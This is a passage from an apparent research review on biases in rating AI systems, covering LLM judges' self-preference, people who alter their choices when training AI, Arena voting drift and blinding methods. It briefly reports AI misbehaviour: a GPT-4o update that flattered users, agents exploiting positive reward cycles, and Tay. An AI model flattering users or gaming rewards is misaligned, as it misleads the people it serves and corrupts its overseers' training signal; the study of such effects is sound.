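Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference in medicine. They took 620 questions that American clinicians had put to a medical search service and had eight models answer each one. Every model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, without knowing who had written them. The measure of self-preference for one answer is:

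self-preference = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

First place counts as 1, so a positive result means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Because all the judges rank the same answer, writing well does not by itself raise a model's self-preference score. Claude Opus 5, for example, ranked its answers above 99% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked them highly, so its self-preference was only 0.97 places.

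Every judge favoured itself, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The amount ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was similar (1.26) when the judges were given no scoring criteria and asked only for an overall ranking.

For 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking with each answer's true author shown. Self-preference fell from 1.24 places to 1.15, a change of −0.094 (95% interval −0.148 to −0.040). The original bias therefore didn't come from seeing the names, which slightly reduced it. They suggest that judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning that resemble their own. A judge may also have learned in training what a good medical answer looks like and written its own answers to match. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the rankings can't show whether a judge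 overrated its own answers or the others underrated them.

### Why the studies disagree about names

The medical study measured self-preference, the gap between the average rank other judges give an answer and the rank its author gives it. Names can change the rankings without changing that gap. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the study's change of less than a tenth of a place and judges that reverse their verdict when a name changes. Suppose the other judges rank an answer third on average and its author ranks it second, so self-preference is 1. If the names are then revealed, the author is a model with an excellent reputation, and every judge moves the answer up one place, the ranks become second and first, and self-preference is still 1.

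The effect of a reputation that all judges share therefore cancels out of the measure, just as a polite rater's bonus cancels out of a comparison when every answer receives it. In the medical result, names barely changed how much judges favoured themselves, but this does not show how much the names changed the rankings, where Saraf and colleagues found their largest effects.

The medical study also used only true names. If a judge already favours its own writing style, a correct name adds little, because the style already leads the judge to the same answer. A false name can change the judge's verdict a lot because it conflicts with the style.

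Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of both style and reputation. They gave ten models 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as an event or a character, and asked each model to pick the 20 it found most useful. The models wrote nothing, so wording could not reveal which model had made a selection. The same models then scored the selections from one to seven for qualities such as originality and coherence.

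Without labels, most judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. That difference fell to nearly zero (0.003 points) after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges. Those two had put at least 81% of their scores for each quality they scored on two neighbouring values. With them included, the adjusted difference was 0.18 points.

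Chae and colleagues then added labels that read only "your own selection" or "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, whether or not it was true. All ten judges shifted in that direction. Compared with their scores without labels, six of them rated work labeled as their own higher and work labeled as another model's lower.

So a judge with nothing else to go on can be swayed by being told that the work is its own. In the medical study, each judge read eight full answers and could tell them apart by style and substance. The answers also varied widely in quality. Claude Opus 5 came first in 69% of the rankings, and the two Qwen models almost never did. Chae and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately paired selections of nearly equal quality. As with human raters, bias is more likely to decide the outcome when there is little else to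 separate the options.

The size of the effect also depends on whether raters vote or give scores. In the blog experiment, false names moved the votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points but moved the scores by no more than 12. When three posts are about equally good, a small advantage can change which one a rater prefers, and a vote records only that preference. Chae and colleagues' shift of 0.43 on a seven-point scale is closer to the changes in scores than to the changes in votes.

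The label's effect may also depend on what judges are asked to rate, though not in a consistent direction. Chae and colleagues repeated their test on research proposals, which the judges rated from one to ten. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points and also raised the novelty score, but slightly lowered the feasibility score. A label can apparently change what a judge expects of the work as well as how much the judge likes it.

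### Whether AI judges are better than people

Two of the experiments gave people and AI models the same task, with opposite results on which group was more biased by the labels. People were very generous to fallacious comments attributed to humans, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the comments nearly the same ratings whatever the label. On literary passages, the AI models were more biased than people. Haverals and Martin found that thirteen models chose the GPT-4 passage 30% of the time with correct labels and 64% of the time with swapped ones. That gap of 34 percentage points amounts to about 125 Elo points, and the gap for people was 14 percentage points.

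Queneau's fame doesn't explain the AI judges' bias, which was about as large when Haverals and Martin used the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and even when they credited the machine's passage to "an award-winning AI". They didn't test these other labels on people, so his fame may still account for some of the human judges' bias.

Judging literary style is more a matter of taste than spotting a fallacy, which could explain the contrast but not why people showed the opposite pattern, with a large effect for fallacies and a modest one for style. The procedures also differed. The fallacy judges rated one comment at a time under one label, while the literary judges chose between two passages with contrasting labels. Researchers would have to run both procedures on both kinds of text to separate the effect of the subject from that of the procedure.

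Sun, Wu and colleagues report that AI judges, like people, trust content more when it is labelled as human-authored, and they cautiously suggest that training on human preferences causes this. Haverals and Martin also mention preference training as a possible cause. Neither experiment tests this explanation, and the models could just as easily have learned the bias from the many essays and comments in their training text that disparage machine writing. Comparing one model's judgments before and after preference training would help to settle the question. If preference training is responsible, a label effect in one generation of human raters could affect later models both through the reward model and through the AI judges used to train them.

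## Experiments with people who know their feedback trains the machine

Raters who know that a machine will learn from their scores may adjust those scores to influence what it does next. A cookery teacher might praise a pupil's first edible omelette more warmly than it deserves, then criticise a decent one so that he doesn't get careless. Both remarks are inaccurate as grades, but they are meant to improve the pupil's cooking. Researchers have studied this kind of behaviour with bargaining games that supposedly train an AI, and with simple agents that people teach through praise and punishment.

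### Turning down money to teach fairness

In the ultimatum game, two players divide a sum of money. The proposer suggests a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments in which people responded to offers from an AI or another person. They told some participants that their choices would train an AI proposer, and told the others nothing about training. Participants who thought they were training an AI held out for fairer offers, even at a cost to themselves and whether or not they could benefit later. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to a WashU news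 release, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024).

The same team had described two such experiments in detail a year earlier. For the first, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) analysed responses from 213 people, who each received 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Offers of $3 or less counted as unfair. The training group, who expected to meet the AI in a later session with larger bonuses, rejected more unfair offers than the control group did (*d* of about 0.36, calculated from the published test statistic). The two groups treated fair offers alike.

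That group could have been training the AI to make them better offers. In the second experiment, with 335 people, some participants expected to meet the AI again, while others learned that only other people would face it. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, with a *d* of about 0.62 and 0.69 respectively. The two training groups did not differ detectably, and a gap of much more than 0.3 between them is unlikely. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a further version, with similar results, in which nobody in the study would meet the AI.

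Rejecting an unfair offer cost very little. The bonus was 5% of the winnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 lost a participant 15 cents if that round was chosen, or well under a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher. Small stakes may be realistic for AI ratings, though, since raters usually lose nothing by giving a harsh score.

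A more serious problem is that the training group saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round, and the control group didn't. A webcam suggests somebody is watching. Some participants may have rejected stingy offers to look principled, or because they guessed what the researchers expected. Showing the control group the same webcam with a different explanation would have helped separate these motives from a wish to teach the AI.

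### After the training stops

Treiman and colleagues later invited their participants to play again and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one in the first session kept up their changed behaviour. The researchers conclude that it had become a habit. Some participants may instead have wanted to act consistently with their earlier choices, which would produce the same data. In the news release, Kool says the team hadn't asked about motives and that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences.

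If raters of AI systems form similar habits, someone who moves from training work to evaluation work may keep giving scores meant to teach the system instead of neutral ones, even after being told that the scores are only for evaluation.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments in which fairness conflicted with profit. The researchers told participants that they were training an AI responder, which would later answer proposals from them or from other participants. Accepting unfair offers would have earned participants more immediately, and could have earned them more later, because a responder that accepts low offers is profitable for whoever makes the proposals. Participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as intuition overriding calculation, but a person who had thought carefully and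 wanted the AI to insist on fairness would also have rejected them.

Knowing about the training may not be enough to change behaviour. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most chose not to read how the AI would use them. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information rejected unfair offers more often, and a brief explanation had about as much effect as a detailed one.

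Participants chose whether to read, so the readers may already have cared more about fairness. If that were the whole explanation, the non-readers should have been somewhat less likely to reject unfair offers than an ordinary group, because the strictest people would have been among the readers. The non-readers weren't noticeably less likely to reject them, but readers were a minority, and their absence might have lowered the average too little to detect.

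People who train an algorithm don't always become fairer when they learn that it will affect others. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021), one member of each pair chose 30 times between two ways of dividing points with a partner who had no say. An algorithm learned from these choices and then made one more, which affected both players' earnings. Telling the deciders that the algorithm would also choose for a future pair made no significant difference to their choices, even when they would receive a share of that pair's earnings. They became less selfish when there was a 50% chance that the algorithm's choice would give them their partner's payoff instead of their own.

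This seems to conflict with the ultimatum experiments, where people gave up money to make an AI fair to strangers. But Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew they were training an AI with people who didn't, while everyone in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment knew. Both results make sense if people change their behaviour when they know a machine is learning from them, but change it little more when they find out whom the machine will affect.

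### Rewarding a bad dog for getting better

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green squares. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, whose labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

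The researchers told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a safe detour and a good dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, so all participants judged the same first step, but from dogs with different histories.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback | Median feedback |
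|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. The difference between the alright and good dogs was not statistically significant.

In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, an unflattering description lowered people's ratings of a chatbot, but here the dog with the worst reputation got the best score for the same step. That fits with participants encouraging progress, but the detour may simply have looked better to people who had just watched the dog trample through the green squares twice. Every participant was training the dog, so the experiment can't show whether people who were only grading it would have scored it differently.

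MacGlashan and colleagues argue that rewarding improvement is a good way to teach, because it gives the learner a direction even while its behaviour is still poor. They describe such feedback with a quantity called the advantage:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *Q* is the long-run value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *V* is the value of behaving as the agent currently does. As the agent adopts a better action, *V* rises towards *Q* and the advantage shrinks towards zero. A teacher who follows this rule praises a good action less once the agent takes it routinely, and may start to punish a mediocre action they once praised.

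### How a learner can settle for poor work

Suppose a woman is teaching a chatbot to write letters of complaint, and scores each letter by how much it improves on the chatbot's usual work. Its usual letters deserve 1 out of 10. It tries a firmer style that deserves 4, so she gives it +3. The chatbot adopts that style, so its usual standard is now 4. Next it tries including dates and receipts. That letter deserves 6, so she gives it +2.

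A learner that treats her scores as measures of quality will record 3 for the firm style and 2 for the letter with receipts, so it will go back to the firm style, although that letter was worse. A learner that knows how she scores can add each score to the earlier standard, which gives 1 + 3 = 4 for the firm letter and 4 + 2 = 6 for the letter with receipts, and choose correctly.

If she keeps scoring, the mistake may correct itself, since further letters in the firm style will earn 0 and lower that style's average. It won't if the developer stops collecting scores after the first two. The mistake also requires the second improvement to be smaller than the first, since a perfect letter would have earned +6 and won easily.

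MacGlashan and colleagues produced a related failure in a real robot trained with TAMER, an algorithm that treats each piece of feedback as an example of how much reward an action deserves. They gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. The robot then moved forward. That single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered the robot's estimate for staying still below its estimate for moving. The researchers built this scenario to expose the flaw, so it doesn't show how often the flaw causes trouble.

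Treating praise as a reward to collect can also go wrong if a teacher gives more praise than blame. If a dog gets +5 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step back, it can gain 3 points per round trip by pacing back and forth, and these gains stop once it reaches the goal. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which such loops, known as positive reward cycles, led to unwanted behaviour.

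Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as a comment on the agent's current behaviour, so any praise for an action makes it more likely. It learned all five tasks they tried on the robot, while TAMER learned three. But one of the researchers did the training, and used the strategies that COACH was designed for. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can perform suboptimally even when feedback is based on the advantage, and so rewards improvement. They proposed a revised version and proved that it converges.

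### Teaching or politeness

If a polite rater adds 0.4 stars to every answer, the extra stars contain no information about the answers. But a teacher's extra points may show that an answer was better than the ones before it, and a developer who removes them as bias loses that information. To use it, the developer has to know what the teacher was comparing the answer with.

So far, participants' behavior looks more like teaching than politeness. People training an AI proposer rejected more of the offers they disliked, whereas politeness would have led them to accept more. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person had no detectable effect on their decisions. The dog trainers were also willing to punish a dog that was no longer improving.

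With chatbots, politeness and the wish to teach could push ratings the same way, so an experiment would have to vary who asks for the rating separately from how it will be used. Either the chatbot or a plain form would ask, and the researchers would tell half of each group that the chatbot learns from ratings and the other half that nobody will use them for training. If raters are polite, the chatbot should get higher scores when it asks, even from raters told that their ratings won't train it. If they are teaching, their scores should change when they believe it can learn, whether the chatbot or the form asks. Each rater should take part only once, because the ultimatum experiments suggest that people can keep teaching after it no longer serves a purpose.

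A second experiment could separate the effect of teaching from the effect of a low starting point. Raters would watch a chatbot improve, then half of them would learn that it can't change any further, and all of them would score an answer. If both groups were equally generous, they were probably reacting to the contrast with the chatbot's earlier work.

### From games and virtual dogs to language models

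Treiman and colleagues say their 2023 results generalise only to situations like the ultimatum game. In the game, rejecting an offer punishes another player, costs the responder money and expresses a view about fairness. Choosing the clearer of two explanations of photosynthesis does none of these and gives the rater less reason to make a point.

The dog trainers could also see how the learner had behaved before. Arena visitors and many paid workers judge answers from unnamed models, so they usually can't tell whether an answer is an improvement. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day can tell, and after weeks of invented references might give a thumbs-up to an answer whose references are real but irrelevant. If the developer combines that click with ratings of a later, better version, the reward model may learn that irrelevant references are good enough.

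Preference labels offer some protection. If a rater judges two answers against the same earlier standard, that standard doesn't affect which answer they prefer. The asker's effect cancels out in the same way. In the letter example, a rater comparing the letters directly would have preferred the one with receipts.

Comparisons don't protect against raters who use their votes to promote a general rule. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is shorter, and one rater in ten always picks the shorter answer because they think chatbot answers are too long. If the other nine are evenly split, the shorter answer wins 55% of the time. A reward model trained on those votes will tend to favour brevity, which might suit most users or only the raters who were trying to teach it.

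Some people who know they are training a chatbot try to make it behave badly. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recount that users deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and that Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours.

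## What rating systems in use show

Comparison sites and chat products collect far more ratings than any experiment, from people asking their own questions. These ratings show how people behave in ordinary use, but people usually choose which model to use and whether to rate it, rather than being randomly assigned. Raters who know a model's name may therefore also differ from other raters in what they ask and how strictly they judge.

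### Arena's anonymous and named votes

In Arena's Battle mode, the site picks two models and shows their answers without the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes four possible votes: the first answer, the second answer, "tie" and "both are bad". Visitors who can't decide can keep chatting with both models before voting. The request for a vote comes from the site rather than from either model, so any politeness to the asker should benefit both answers equally.

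After Arena reveals the models' names, it draws a new pair, even if the voter stays in the same chat, so voters can't simply use what they just learned in the next vote.

Voters sometimes learn a model's name before they vote, for instance because the model identifies itself. Arena's operators filter out conversations that mention a model or its developer, according to Chiang and colleagues. Researchers collecting data on the site for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Arena's rankings, asked the models "Who are you?", partly so that Arena would discard their votes. The filter can't detect when a voter recognises a model from its style.

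Arena also has a Side by Side mode, in which visitors pick two models by name and know which is which when they vote. Arena keeps these votes for research but leaves them out of the public rankings. It doesn't seem to have published a comparison of these votes with its anonymous ones.

A comparison of anonymous and named votes would be hard to interpret. Suppose one model wins half its anonymous votes against a rival but 58% of its named ones. The model's reputation could explain the difference, but so could a difference in who voted. People who deliberately choose those two models may be programmers deciding which subscription to buy, and the first model may really be better at programming.

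To isolate the effect of model names on votes, Arena would have to show the names before the vote in a random sample of ordinary battles. For one pair of models, an 80% chance of detecting a shift in win rate from 50% to 53% would require about 4,400 votes with names shown and 4,400 without. In early August 2024, the site received roughly 5,800 votes a day across all its models.

Chiang and colleagues explain that Arena concentrates votes on models of similar strength, where the ranking is least certain. Bias from seeing the models' names would change the most outcomes in these close comparisons, so hiding the names is especially useful on Arena.

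Anonymous votes can still be poor. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes apathetic votes, cast by people with no reason to take care; arbitrary votes, cast between answers that are hard to tell apart; and adversarial votes, cast to promote a particular model. Apathetic and arbitrary votes mostly add noise. Adversarial votes push the ranking in one direction, but the voter first has to work out which model wrote which answer.

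The same paper suggests discouraging apathy by asking voters for written reasons. That might deter people who click at random, but people can give detailed reasons for a biased choice, as in Bangalore.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Raters' standards can change even when they don't know which model they are rating. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 anonymous Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes between models with fixed versions, such as dated releases that the developer had promised not to alter, and found that voters increasingly rejected both answers.

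| What Chen and colleagues measured | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "Both are bad", same pair of models | +1.71 |
| "Both are bad", same voter over time | +1.90 |
| "Both are bad", same voter judging the same pair again | +2.30 |
| "Both are bad" on a voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | +1.25 |
| Ties, same pair of models | −0.09 |
| Stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner, 2024 only | 0.00 |

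On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad", so an increase of 1.71 percentage points a month is large. Fourteen pairs of models were compared often in both years, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder questions could also explain the increase. Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, subject, difficulty and length, which lowered it only to 1.57 points. On easy English questions it was 1.30 points. However, the records contain no text, so they couldn't check how people judged the same answers to the same questions. They also identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people sharing a connection.

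In 2024, voters' choices between answers were much steadier than their use of "both are bad". The stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend, while the "both are bad" share for the same pairs rose by 11 to 14 points, depending on the method. During 2023, when there were far fewer votes, the stronger model's share fell to as much as 9.4 points below its starting level, and it never fully recovered.

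The average model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" rose from 19.4% to 20.6% of all votes, including those on new models. Chen and colleagues think people came to expect more as they got used to better models.

If voters' expectations rose, they rose slowly. Voters who had just seen a stronger model were no harsher in their next vote. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a web page changed people's expectations of a chatbot within minutes.

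The data don't record which AI systems people used elsewhere, and they can't show whether voters wanted more from an answer or noticed more flaws in it. Some voters may also have rejected two mediocre answers to help improve future models, since Arena tells visitors that it shares some of their feedback with developers.

This drift makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Suppose a company's chatbot asks users to rate it until January, when the company switches to a plain form. By April, the share of satisfied users has dropped by five points, and the company concludes that politeness to the chatbot had raised it by that much. But drift alone could explain the drop. On Arena, the share of votes rejecting both of two models rose by about five points in three months, although neither the models nor the asker had changed. To measure the effect of politeness, the company should have randomly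 assigned users to the chatbot or the form during the same weeks.

A rating system can measure drift in its votes using models that haven't changed. For each of 18 fixed models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average increase in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

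When a reward model is trained on absolute ratings, the date of a rating matters as well as its source. An answer that raters accepted in 2023 might have failed in 2024, and a developer who pools ratings from both years will give the reward model contradictory examples.

### When the speaker asks for its own score

The Alexa Prize was closer to the Stanford politeness experiment. In this Amazon competition, university teams built bots to chat about everyday topics. People who said "Alexa, let's chat" to an Amazon speaker talked to one of the bots without knowing which team had made it. Afterwards, the speaker asked them how they felt about talking to that bot again, on a scale of one to five. The question came from the same device as the conversation, so users could easily have thought the bot was asking about itself.

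Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, used ratings from the competition. They describe these scores as biased and highly variable between users, which makes it hard to tell whether a four-star conversation was better than a three-star one. They trained a model to compare conversations and had it discard ratings that conflicted with those of similar conversations. Like the agreement filter in HelpSteer3-Preference, this method can remove careless scores but not generosity that nearly all users share.

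The speaker itself asked for every rating in the competition, so the ratings can't show whether its asking made people more generous. High scores could reflect politeness, enjoyment or the novelty of chatting with a speaker. People who walked away without answering left no score, and they may have been the most bored. To test whether the asker mattered, Amazon would have had to send a randomly chosen group of users a form that plainly came from someone else.

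Politeness would have distorted the contest's outcome only if people were more reluctant to give low scores to some bots, such as charming ones, than to others.

### Thumbs and choices inside chat products

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses too readily. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

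In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said its April 2025 GPT-4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and believed that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal.

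Liking flattery is a different bias from politeness, though the episode can be mistaken for politeness on the users' part. Suppose a man shows a chatbot his plan to open a shop that sells only left-handed scissors, and it calls the plan brilliant. If he clicks thumbs-up because he enjoyed the praise, he is sincerely reporting his reaction, and he would probably give a researcher the same verdict. He would be polite if he thought the answer was useless but clicked thumbs-up to spare the chatbot.

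The two biases need different remedies. Collecting the rating on a neutral form should reduce politeness, but not the man's enjoyment of the praise. Having him choose between two of the chatbot's answers should cancel politeness too, but if only one of them flatters him, he may choose it for that reason. The GPT-4o update is therefore evidence that ratings from real users can push a model in a bad direction, but not that users were polite to it.

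Some products ask for comparisons instead of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, occasionally asks users of its chat tool to compare two answers during their normal work. Users can skip the question or opt out altogether. The answers appear without model names, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Methodology*, and the company uses the votes to rank models.

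According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, the Showdown interface nudges users to continue with the model they voted for. This gives them a selfish reason to vote honestly, since voting for the worse answer out of kindness could leave them with the worse model. Clicking a thumbs button has no such immediate consequence.

However, the votes come only from people who choose to compare the answers. If people in a hurry skip the question whenever both answers look adequate, conversations where one answer was clearly wrong will count for more in the rankings. And since voters don't see the names, the votes can't show how seeing them would have changed the results.

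### How people talk to chatbots

Most people don't show politeness in their messages to Claude. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations from Claude's consumer website in April and May 2026. Anthropic supplied the data in aggregated form, and an AI model sorted each conversation by the user's tone.

| Tone | What the category covers | Share of conversations |
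|---|---|---|
| Rude | Hostile, dismissive or demeaning language | 0.9% |
| Blunt | Bare requests, with no softening and no acknowledgement of the answers | 81.5% |
| Neutral | Matter-of-fact, without the usual marks of politeness | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedging or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Deferential | Excessive apology or hedging | 0.4% |

Blunt and neutral requests are hard to tell apart. "Summarise this report in 200 words" could be either, so the combined figure of 93% is more reliable than the 81.5%.

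The check on the AI's labels was also weak. For each feature they studied, Shao and colleagues compared the AI's labels with their own on ten conversations from another dataset. The labels initially agreed 56% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until agreement on the same conversations reached 100%, which doesn't show how accurate the labels were on other conversations.

A smaller study suggests that courtesy is more common in some settings. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) examined 30 conversations in which people followed recipes with a chat assistant secretly operated by a person. Sixteen people fell into the least polite group, whose members typed things like "next" and rarely said thank you. Another six asked many questions and were occasionally appreciative, seven were regularly polite,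 and one was extremely polite. That participant never wrote "please", so counting such words would not have identified them as the most polite.

Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, cite earlier research finding that people are more direct with AI than with other people, and that their politeness fades faster during a conversation with AI than with a person. A chatbot that asks for a rating at the end of a conversation may therefore reach people when they are least inclined to be polite.

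### Why blunt requests don't prove frank ratings

A passenger may give a taxi driver directions without saying please and still give five stars for a mediocre ride. In Brown and Levinson's terms, an order threatens the listener's wish to be left free to act, while a low score threatens the wish for approval. A person can ignore the first wish and still respect the second.

Bluntness also saves the user time, as do complaints made during a task, whereas a frank rating usually gains them nothing. Something went wrong in about half of the conversations that Shao and colleagues studied, and users tried to fix it in 78.7% of those, for instance by correcting the model or supplying missing information. People are evidently willing to tell Claude that it has made a mistake, but they need the correction to finish their work and don't need to leave a low rating.

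Behaviour can also change without a matching change in ratings. In Aharoni and Fridlund's mock job interviews, extra courtesy did not come with higher ratings.

Shao and colleagues' tone categories describe whole conversations, not replies to an assistant's questions about itself. In the cooking study, some people became courteous when the assistant apologised, answering with phrases such as "no worries" and "that's okay". Asking "Was I helpful?" may prompt similar courtesy, even from someone who has spent an hour typing bare commands.

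The people who leave ratings may also be unrepresentative of all users. If the 5.6% of users who are polite clicked a rating button five times as often as everyone else, they would supply about 23% of the ratings. If they added 0.4 stars to each rating out of politeness, the average would rise by about 0.09 stars, compared with 0.02 if everyone rated equally often.

A company with access to both users' messages and their ratings could check whether polite users rate answers higher. A positive result wouldn't show that politeness had inflated the scores, because polite users may get different answers. Elsweiler and colleagues had AI models play users with different manners in 18,000 simulated cooking conversations. Messages in the question-asking style drew replies up to 90% longer than terse ones did, with up to 38% more pieces of information. A user who rates a fuller answer higher may be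 rating it accurately.

### Interviews about AI, by an AI

Anthropic's 2025 account of Anthropic Interviewer lists demand characteristics as one of the tool's limitations. Two others are that the participants came from platforms for paid online work and that people may not describe their own behaviour accurately.

In the interviews, 65% of participants said AI mainly helped them with their work rather than doing it for them. But Anthropic had earlier classified actual Claude conversations and found the two kinds of use about equally common, at 47% and 49% respectively. Participants may have wanted to seem in charge of their work, a form of social desirability bias. They may also have used other AI products, or used AI differently from typical Claude users.

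The results also depend on how the categories are defined. Shao and colleagues applied a different scale to conversations from 2026 and put 72% in a category where the person leads and the AI assists, and only 18.2% in those where the AI does most or all of the task. This is closer to what the interviewees had said, so a mismatch between an interview and a usage log is weak evidence that people were protecting their image.

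People also give Claude their views on AI outside interviews. Shao and colleagues found 17,004 conversations that touched on AI's effect on jobs and careers, and had the model rate how optimistic each user sounded. It rated 63% as optimistic, 2% as pessimistic, and the rest as neutral or mixed.

This might be courtesy, since a person who tells Claude that AI will ruin their profession is criticising something close to Claude itself. But people who dread AI may avoid chatbots, and the AI doing the labelling may have counted a cheerful request for help automating invoices as optimism about the future of work. To test whether the listener matters, researchers would have to randomly assign people to give their views either to Claude or on a form that only researchers would read.

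## Blinding and interface design, and how well they work

A developer who distrusts a set of ratings can hide the rated system's name from raters (blinding), or change who asks for the rating and how. Blinding addresses the label effect but not politeness to the asker, which calls for a different form or different wording. Many methods for checking whether blinding worked come from medicine, where researchers try to keep patients and doctors from knowing who received the real treatment.

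### Taking the names off

Deleting the heading above an answer isn't enough to hide which model wrote it, because the answer itself may name the model or its developer. Logos, file names and the speed at which text appears can also identify the model. Each comparison needs a new code for each model, because a rater who has read twenty answers from "System 4" will have an opinion of System 4.

Label experiments such as Zhu and colleagues' are good evidence for removing names, since withholding the labels prevented the shift towards texts marked as human. Removing names has a small drawback, though, because a filter that discards any answer in which a model names itself will mostly discard conversations about the model, leaving little evidence of how well it handles such conversations. Cutting only the sentence that names the model keeps the conversation, but raters then judge an edited answer.

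Removing names also may not blind raters who have already seen which chatbot wrote each answer. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 volunteers rate nameless answers from ten chatbots. But the volunteers had collected the answers themselves, by pasting 62 questions into each chatbot's website, and most of them used language models at least 40 times a week. Some may have remembered or recognised which chatbot wrote what, and Aledhari and colleagues describe no test of whether they could. Claude and Gemini averaged about 3 out of 5 for closeness to a reference answer, while the other eight averaged just under 2. Knowing which chatbot wrote each answer probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the design can't show how much it explains. Having one group collect the answers and another rate them would have avoided the problem.

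### Order, and when to reveal the name

Raters may favour whichever answer they read first. If one model always comes first, this bias will look like a preference for that model. For example, if coming first adds 0.2 to an answer's log odds of winning, the first of two equally good answers wins 55% of the time. If the order is random, raters still favour the first answer, but both models benefit equally. Each model wins 55% of comparisons when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, which averages to 50%.

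Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used AI models as judges and shuffled the answers separately for each judge, so that no single order could bias them all in the same direction.

Order also matters over a long session. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people whether news articles came from a person or a machine, and accuracy fell after about 30 articles in a row. If raters of chatbot answers tire in a similar way, they will read answers less carefully from a model that always appears late. Randomising the order avoids this and takes almost no effort, though position still adds noise to each vote.

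Some sites, including Arena, reveal the models' names after each vote. The names can't influence that vote, and seeing them satisfies visitors' curiosity, which may be one reason they vote at all. But visitors also learn what each model's answers look like, so they may recognize the model in later votes.

An experiment on a similar task suggests that people learn from such lessons. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants tried to tell GPT-4o's writing from people's. Those randomly assigned to get feedback after every text became significantly more accurate. Exposure alone doesn't seem to help. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who had seen more mixed human and AI content online were no better at telling the two apart.

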